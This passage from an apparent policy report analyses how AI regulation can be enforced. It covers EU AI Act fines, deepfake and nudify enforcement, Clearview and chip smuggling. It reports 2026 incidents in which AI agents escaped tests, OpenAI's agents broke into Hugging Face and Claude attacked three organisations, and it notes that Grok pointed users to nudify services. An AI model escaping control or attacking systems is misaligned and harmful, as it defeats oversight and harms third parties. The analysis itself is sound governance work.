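The pollution and safety studies both found diffusion of benefits. One reason is that a paper mill's customers want paper, not pollution, so stopping one mill from dumping waste leaves no unmet demand that would give rivals a reason to start dumping. An AI company that skips safety tests resembles the mill, because its customers want the model, not the lack of testing. A company that sells a forbidden capability is closer to a drug dealer, because its customers want the forbidden product itself.

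### Whether firms move to escape the rules

A company can also respond by moving the regulated work to a more lenient place, which would be displacement. Economists have studied this most closely for pollution, as the pollution haven hypothesis. Early studies found little sign of it, but governments tend to adopt strict rules where there is already a lot of polluting industry, which can make it look as if strict rules don't drive industry away, or even attract it.

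Later studies dealt with this by following the same places, industries or firms as the rules changed, and they did find movement.

- Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that came under strict air-quality rules in the 1970s with those that did not. Over 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others.
- Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.
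- Rema Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals subject to the same air-quality rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not favour developing countries in particular.

Greenstone's figure includes jobs that disappeared as well as jobs that moved, and it counts a job that moved from a strict county to a lenient one twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. Hanna's figures are the most direct evidence of displacement by the same firms, and they show that the companies expanded abroad a little faster but kept most of their business where it was. Factories are expensive to move, and for most industries pollution control is a small part of total costs.

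AI training could move more easily than manufacturing in one respect, because a developer can rent computing power in another country without building anything. Its researchers are harder to move, and so is access to enough advanced chips and electricity. The larger difference is that American air-quality rules applied to the plant, so a firm could build elsewhere and ship the goods back, while the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a model to the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply with the Act unless it gave up its European customers.

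Some companies may withdraw at least some products from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new set of models from Europe, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. For the EU, such a withdrawal still removes the risk from selling the model there, but it doesn't prevent harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack on a European hospital by a model that the developer uses only in-house.

### Legal powers and open cases

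The EU has the most developed enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the text as amended to July 2026, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole group, so a parent company cannot lower the maximum fine by operating through a small subsidiary.

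The Commission can impose the same fine for obstruction, which includes giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a required measure, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Without this fine, a company with something to hide would do best to say nothing. Separate rules cover AI systems built for particular uses, with a maximum fine for prohibited practices of €35 million or 7% of turnover, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows.

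The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules on general-purpose models. Its first cases are likely to concern incidents in summer 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

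The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal research. If it doesn't, a developer can run its most dangerous experiments without breaking the Act, provided it doesn't sell the result.

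On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under much older laws, its statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Nuisance law has an advantage over the AI Act here because it concerns the danger to the public, whether or not the company has put a model on sale. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes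 a group of 15 states that has demanded answers from OpenAI about the same incident.

No federal statute gives an American regulator comparable powers, but three proposals in Congress would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

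| Proposal | Main mechanism | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for what models do to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt could come almost at once |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company may release an advanced model | Relies on independent organisations for testing |
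| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

For now the federal government relies on agreements. On 30 September the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had accepted a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation built on audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The government also operates a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing of models. It had not published the framework by mid-October, and companies can hardly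 weigh the risk of breaking rules whose penalties are not public.

### When the European fine is large enough

Becker's condition for deterrence is that the chance of punishment times the size of the penalty must exceed the gain from the violation. It can be applied directly to the AI Act, which states its penalties in numbers. Where the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, the fixed sum sets the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million, and the percentage sets it for larger ones.

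| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance of the full fine | At a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €7.5 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €15 million | €75 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million | €300 million |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined at most €600 million. If breaking a rule would bring it €300 million, the fine deters it only when the chance of paying the full amount is above 50%. If the breach would bring in €3 billion, the fine alone never deters it, because the developer would keep €2.4 billion even if it were certain to pay the full fine.

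The relevant gain is what the breach adds to the company's earnings, which is usually much less than the model earns in total. If a model will bring in €5 billion a year and skipping an evaluation lets the company launch two months earlier, the gain is at most about €830 million, which is still more than the maximum fine. The gain would be smaller if some customers would have bought two months later anyway, and could be larger in a race where the first company to release a model keeps many of the customers.

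Delay weakens the threat further. If the fine arrives four years after the breach and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, €600 million is worth about €410 million when it decides whether to break the rules. A breach that would earn the company €300 million is then profitable unless the chance of the full fine exceeds 73%. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum, and the Act requires them to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

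The chance of punishment is hard to estimate. Regulators know all of the few frontier developers, so the Commission could watch each one far more closely than the Environmental Protection Agency watches factories. But it would have to learn about events inside the companies. California alleges that OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If that is correct, a regulator that depends on a developer's own reports would miss escapes that the developer missed or chose not to report. Government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would probably raise the chance of detection more than a higher fine would raise deterrence. Auditors could do part of the same work if they had enough access.

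### What a market ban adds

The power to restrict or withdraw a model changes the calculation because the ban takes away future sales, on top of the fine:

p × (fine + profit lost through the ban) > gain

Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and earns €1.5 billion a year there after costs. Losing that market for three years would cost it €4.5 billion, and the fine would bring the total to €5.1 billion. That would deter a breach worth €3 billion to the developer if the chance of punishment were above 59%, whereas the fine alone would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

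This is the favourable case for deterrence. The Act allows the Commission to restrict a model but not to exclude the company, so a developer with an older, compliant model could keep many of its customers. If that reduced the loss from €4.5 billion to €1.5 billion, the total punishment would be €2.1 billion, and the €3 billion breach would be profitable again. A ban would also be unpopular with European businesses that had built their products on the model, so a developer may expect the Commission to hesitate, which would weaken the deterrent.

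Unlike a fine, an EU ban on a model has an incapacitating effect even when it deters nobody, because it stops the company from supplying the model there and the company cannot pay to continue. But the developer can still sell the model elsewhere and use it in its own research. An American order to halt would reach further, since most frontier developers have their staff and much of their computing power in the United States. The order that California is seeking could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, regardless of what it sells or where its customers are.

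### Companies too small to pay

A fine can take only what a company owns. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 million has €2 million in assets and earns €3 million from an unlawful model, and its owners pay themselves that €3 million as it comes in. The maximum fine, €15 million, is one and a half times the company's annual sales, but it would take only €2 million and leave the owners €1 million ahead, even if the fine was certain. Raising the maximum to €50 million would change nothing. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

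A government must also be able to collect the fines it imposes. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has left several European privacy fines unpaid. For small companies outside the EU, the size of a fine may matter less than whether they have a bank account or customer that EU authorities can reach.

Among small firms, the heavy maximum applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and most small companies build services on other firms' models. Under the Act's rules for those services, a small company faces the lower of the two amounts. At a turnover of €10 million, that is 3%, or €300,000, which the company can probably pay and may treat as a cost of doing business.

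Shutdown orders do more against small companies because they remove income as well as assets, but the owners can register a new company and start again. Regulators in other fields deal with this by pursuing individuals. British courts, for example, can disqualify a director from running any company for up to 15 years. Like the warnings to named gang members in Boston, such an order targets a person, so it still applies if they move to another company. It also threatens owners whose companies have no assets, because they can still lose the right to run a company. This approach is consistent with limited evidence in the Campbell review that managers respond to regulation more reliably than their companies do. It cannot be used against an owner whom the authorities have not identified.

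## Enforcement against AI services so far

Most enforcement against AI services has concerned sexual deepfakes, AI-generated images or videos that show real people in sexual scenes without their consent. The trade resembles the booter trade in that the services cost little to run, their operators are mostly anonymous, and customers want something no lawful company will sell. A few cases involve large companies with lawful products, and those went differently.

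### After MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for such material, closed. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, a notice on the site attributed the closure to a loss of data and to a "critical service provider" permanently ending its service. The notice did not name the provider or give its reason.

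*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studied what happened next on three other forums. One is a large anonymous message board where users ask others to make sexual images of people they know. The paper withholds the names of the other two and calls them Website A and Website B.

They used a synthetic control, a comparison series built from cases that the event should not have affected. For each forum, they looked for a weighted mix of the other pornographic sections that had followed the same path as the deepfake section before the House vote. Suppose the deepfake section had 1,000 posts a week, while two ordinary sections had 800 and 1,400. Two-thirds of 800 plus one-third of 1,400 is also 1,000. If the ordinary sections later rise to 900 and 1,500, the mix predicts 1,100 posts. If the deepfake section actually has 1,500,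 the estimated effect is 400 posts a week. Unlike a forecast from the section's own past, this comparison accounts for anything that affects the whole forum, such as a busy summer.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for every other section, as if the event had affected that one instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the prediction fitted after the event than before it. A deepfake section that ranks first out of 27 has a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

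| Section | Average weekly difference from the prediction | Rank | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, requests (posts) | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes (posts) | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes (newly active contributors) | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated (posts) | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated (newly active contributors) | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
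| Website B, fakes (posts) | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities (posts) | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The gain in posts was about half of the section's weekly average on Website A, a third on the message board and a little over a tenth in Website B's AI-generated section. The message board had so few comparison sections that its p-value could not have fallen below 0.1, however large the gain. The board's figures also count requests rather than images. In a sample of 1,000 of its opening posts, 86% asked for a deepfake. Users choose their own labels on Website B, so part of the rise in "AI-generated" posts may come from people switching from the "celebrities" label.

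### How much the closure explains

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other platforms. Their figures are good evidence that deepfake posting grew, but weaker evidence of where the growth came from.

MrDeepfakes seems to have been too small to account for the increase on other websites. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors on the site over about seven years. That is roughly 130 posts a week, whereas Websites A and B together gained about 840 a week. Nobody has published the site's weekly volume for the period just before it closed. It was probably above the average, but it would have had to be more than six times the average to explain the gains on those two websites alone. Website A also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the vote, more than MrDeepfakes had in its whole existence. That total may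 include some people twice, because anyone who posts again after two months without posting counts as newly active.

Most of the growth therefore probably had another cause, most likely that AI image tools kept getting better and cheaper during 2025. Better tools would have increased posting almost only in the deepfake sections, and a comparison based on ordinary pornography cannot account for that. If so, the vote and the closure may even have prevented some posts, but no one could have detected it.

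The timing also makes it harder to attribute the growth to the House vote. Website A began to exceed its predicted number of posts in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and at about the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to 16 March, the average gain hardly changed (763 posts a week instead of 737), which suggests that the growth was well under way before the vote. The message board had been offline from 14 to 25 April, which disturbed the baseline for its count.

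The study covers the law's announcement much more than its application. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three forums was removing images. Their data end more than seven months before 19 May 2026, when the duty to remove images took effect and the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, began to enforce it. The pollution research gives some reason to expect a larger effect from enforcement, since paper mills ignored warning letters but reacted to fines.

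Still, the trade's history suggests that displacement is likely. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. That same year, two large American sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of new laws against sex trafficking. A 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that advertisements and visitors at offshore sites rose significantly within months.

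### The market for nudify tools

People share deepfakes on forums, but most people who make them use a nudify tool, which is a website, app or chatbot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude image. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 such websites in March 2026, with a combined total of about 40 million visitors a month. Some images cost as little as $1. Three years earlier, the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors at 34 providers. The market has probably grown, although the later search was also wider.

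The websites depend on few suppliers. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the 181. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel, and 65 had registered their domains through Namecheap. The institute stresses that nothing suggests these companies know what their customers do. Many of the sites also share owners. Among 28 sites it examined closely, the institute found at least 12 groups of domains, each run by a single operator. Operators seem to run several domains partly to guard against losing one.

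Cloudflare is more like McColo, the host that spammers used because it was convenient, than a chokepoint. Other companies sell the same service, and the institute notes that operators can switch quickly. Card companies also have less leverage than they had over sellers of counterfeit pills, because many nudify sites pass card payments through cryptocurrency firms.

Apple and Google have more control over their app stores. When the institute searched both stores in March 2026, it easily found nudify apps. By June the same search terms no longer brought them up, so both companies had apparently acted. The effect on use is unknown. More than half of visits to the ten largest nudify websites came directly, from people who typed or had saved the address, and another quarter came from search engines, so these visits did not depend on an app store.

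Operators have also changed how they advertise. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report by Patane covering August 2025 to March 2026, describes Facebook adverts that promised "spicy" videos instead of undressing and led through harmless-looking addresses to the real site. Some of those addresses showed automated checkers a different page. Other promoters hid adverts in documents on university and government websites, which search engines trust. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, promoted a single service for almost a year. Criminologists would class this as displacement by method, and it happened because platforms had begun to remove the plainer adverts.

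People with some technical skill do not need these businesses, because they can download an open-weight image model and adapt it to a particular person with a few photographs. The institute cites research that found nearly 35,000 ready-made adaptations, each designed to imitate a real person. Removing them from a marketplace would not delete the copies that people already have.

### Lawsuits, fines and seizures

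Itai Tech has faced authorities on both sides of the Atlantic. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating the company's nudify site in May 2025 because the site did not check visitors' ages. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports that the company blocked British visitors soon afterwards and later applied to strike itself off the British company register. The £55,000 fine included £5,000 for ignoring Ofcom's questions. Itai Tech paid, and the regulator closed the case, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*.

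The same company, Itai Tech, has not defended itself in California. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024 and later added more. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that two defendants had settled and that Chiu expected default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, against Itai Tech and at least two others. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California", so some may still operate elsewhere. A site that only blocks visitors from one state or country loses little, and those visitors can return through a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

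The British fine was small for this trade. One large nudify service, which Patane does not name, says it has paid $2.6 million to people who refer customers, at up to 40% of the resulting revenue. Patane could not verify the claim. If it is true, those customers alone brought in at least $6.5 million, and a fine of £55,000 would be about 1% of that. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimates that the whole industry makes up to $36 million a year.

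Traffic to the leading sites did not fall during these cases. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. A list of leading sites leaves out those that closed, so total visits across the market may have followed a different trend, but demand had evidently not collapsed.

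American federal enforcement began in earnest in 2026.

- In April a man from Columbus, Ohio, who had harassed former girlfriends with real and AI-generated images became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.
- In May the FTC warned 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they offered victims no way to request removal. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.
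- The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes charges against two men accused of posting thousands of images and videos.
- In June the authorities seized two domains in the first such action under the Act. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* explains that Italian police had reported the site, American investigators gathered evidence, and French police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

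The site seized in June had about 300,000 images, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to French investigators' figures in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized, under state law, sites that had sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites, says many more are* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with a single complaint and that prosecutors had charged nobody.

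The June operation has the better chance of lasting. An operator who keeps his freedom, files and money can register another domain, as many booter operators did. The Manhattan office seems to expect this, since it has said it will watch for the sites under new names. No study has yet measured how deepfake posting changed after any of the 2026 operations, but the method of Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro would suit such a study.

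### Grok, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Large developers have responded faster. In late December 2025, users of X began publicly replying to women's photos by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. After an outcry, access was limited to paying users on 9 January 2026, and stronger safeguards followed on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance between November and the end of March. Most date from the two weeks before 11 January. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

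Some of that fall would have happened anyway as publicity faded. Some demand may also have gone elsewhere. Patane saw users ask Grok which app could make such pictures, and Grok named nudify services and linked to them. In July 2026 xAI also sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such tools but considers the law so broad that it is plainly unconstitutional.

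Italy was the first country whose government stopped a major AI service. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day. It restored access on 28 April, after publishing a clearer account of how it used personal data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine.

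Many users looked for ways round the block instead of waiting for it to end. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Google searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose significantly in Italy, as did use of the anonymity software Tor. They also compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

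Their later study, of more than 36,000 GitHub users, found instead that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A third study, by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. These results are hard to reconcile. Few people yet depended on ChatGPT, which was only four months old. The quick recovery in the first study could mean that programmers had found a way round the block or had managed without the tool.

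Some people used VPNs to get around the Italian order from the start, but it still changed what OpenAI did within a month. It worked because its purpose was to make the company meet conditions, and OpenAI wanted the Italian market. If enforcement were meant to keep people away from a dangerous model, the VPN users would count as failures.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells police a search engine for them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for using people's faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not obeyed its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the European Union and that European law did not apply to it. There is no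 public record that it has paid any of the money.

In the United States, by contrast, Clearview AI settled a case under an Illinois privacy law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 it settled a separate class action by giving the people affected a 23% stake in the company, because it could not afford a large cash payment.

European regulators had some success with Clearview's customers. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police, who cannot move abroad, for using the software. The Dutch regulator has said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which would put pressure on them because they may want to travel to Europe. The fines alone have not made the company delete its images of Europeans' faces.

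### Banned users who come back

AI companies enforce their own rules by closing accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to a Russian influence operation that it had already disrupted the year before. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger case, accusing three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed.

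Closing one account in such a network removes about one twenty-thousandth of its capacity. A ban is a bigger obstacle for an ordinary customer, who needs another phone number or payment card to return, but who can also switch services. The man convicted in Ohio had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave the share of banned users who return, and they could only count the ones they recognise. A company that bans users without checking identities therefore cannot tell whether they have stopped or come back with a new email address.

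### Who complied, who moved and who ignored the order

Targets mostly complied where refusal would have cost them customers or assets, and only as far as that cost reached.

| Target | Response | What refusal would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy | Withdrew, changed its practices and returned | The Italian market, and trouble with other European regulators |
| Itai Tech | Blocked British users and paid; did not respond in California | Further British penalties; little that California could seize |
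| Clearview AI | Settled in the United States; ignored European fines | Its business at home; almost nothing in Europe |
| Website A | Offered no way to request removal | Nothing so far |
| Reseller networks using Claude | Replaced banned accounts | All their sales of Claude, if they had stopped |

Website A is the hardest kind of target in the table. Its registration records point to Belize, it uses several registrars and it changes service providers, so neither a fine nor a single seizure would do much. Website B, by contrast, accepts removal requests, and its deepfake posts grew by a much smaller proportion. Two websites are too few to establish that users prefer sites beyond the law's reach, but if users do, rules that only the more cooperative sites obey will move some of the trade to the less cooperative ones.

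## Export controls on AI chips and access to computing power

A government that cannot enforce its rules against a developer may still be able to deny it hardware. The United States has tried this since October 2022, when its Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia, the leading designer, had made to comply with the earlier limits, but it let H20 sales resume in July.

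Export controls on AI chips target a country, and the Chinese companies that evade them are mostly not rogue AI deployers, since reselling the chips is legal in China. But no other attempt to deny computing power has been as large or lasted as long, so the controls are the best available test of whether computing power is a chokepoint.

### Why computing power looks enforceable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that governments can regulate AI through access to computing power. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a finished model can pass it on. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies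 can design the best chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

The last point matters most because it distinguishes chips from inputs such as McColo's hosting, which spammers could replace within months. The weakness is that a manufacturer can count the chips it sells but cannot track them afterwards. Data centres are easy to spot, but the servers that hold the chips are small enough to move on a pallet.

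### How many chips were smuggled

Researchers measure smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the smuggled chips' total processing speed. An Nvidia B200, for example, counts as about 2.5.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Multiplying the listings by the average stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in late 2024, though sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same stock twice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a third estimate, using two methods:

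- The first starts from chips that indictments and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this for false or exaggerated allegations and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of it comes to light. The result was 530,000.
- The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). After an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, the result was 700,000.

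| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. Its agreement with the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates provides less support than it seems to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's second method copies the CNAS model. Epoch AI's first method depends on the detection rate, which the researchers based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. They let this rate range from 10% to 80%, which changes the total eightfold.

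Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap of more than $3 billion on one route makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, although customs records also differ for innocent reasons.

Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one dealer's stock, worth about $50 million, sold for $103 million. This markup is the "tax" that Caulkins and Reuter described for drugs. A Chinese developer that depends on smugglers gets half to two-thirds as many chips for its money, which slows it down but does not stop it. The heroin in Caulkins and Reuter's example sold on the street for ten times its price at the border, so the tax on chips is low by the standards of illegal markets.

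Demand for smuggled chips also depended on the legal supply. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China during the three months of the H20 ban, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the ban ended. Film piracy similarly fell when paid streaming was an easy alternative. Legal chip sales can reduce smuggling, but they also supply the computing power that export controls are meant to deny.

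### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought cases that range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands.

| Case | Chips | Value | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | Charges in 2026, extended in December |
| Hao Global | About 1,800 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges in 2025 |
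| Janford Realtor | 400 older chips | About $4 million | Charges in 2025 |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that some of its staff sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. They explicitly tie a smaller amount, $510 million in April and May 2025, to deliveries in China.

On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to a case about smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his companies to hide that the orders were for Chinese customers and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Justice Department says one of his companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. An American defendant is awaiting trial, and prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations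 in court.

The new allegation also affects the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases because they seemed to involve different suppliers. Together they account for about 252,000 of its 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. If some servers were counted in both cases, the first method starts from too high a number.

Two cases make up nine-tenths of the alleged total, which is encouraging for enforcement. To replace a smuggler on that scale, a newcomer has to persuade a server maker to sell thousands of chips, and the makers now have more reason to ask where the chips will go. Setting up as a darknet vendor or a booter operator is much easier. The 70 or more dealers inside China are easier to replace than the large smugglers, and American prosecutors cannot reach them.

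So far, though, the prosecutions have not visibly reduced smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The H20 ban contributed to that rise, and the largest case became public only in 2026, so testing whether that case deters smugglers will require figures for 2026 and 2027.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by renting them over the internet from a data centre in another country. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow this if the customer is not under sanctions and does not use the chips for a forbidden purpose, such as military work. None of the smuggling estimates includes rented chips.

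Nobody has reliably measured how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a rough estimate from May 2026, suggests that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for rent. This figure covers the whole rental market, not just the Chinese share, and is more than 13 times Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Even a modest Chinese share would therefore provide as much computing power as all the smuggled chips.

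Cloud providers need to know who their customers are to refuse the forbidden ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and to report foreigners who train large AI models. The department appears never to have finalised the rule. ChinaTalk argues that without a scheme like this the government cannot enforce its existing controls or find out how companies evade them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled chips under export law, but renting them was still generally legal in April, according to Epoch AI.

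Identity checks on customers who rent chips would cover much of the market quickly, because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Smaller providers would be harder to supervise. The checks also fail when a customer rents through a front company. The resellers who ran thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts could probably have registered companies too, although renting thousands of chips for months is more conspicuous than opening a chat account.

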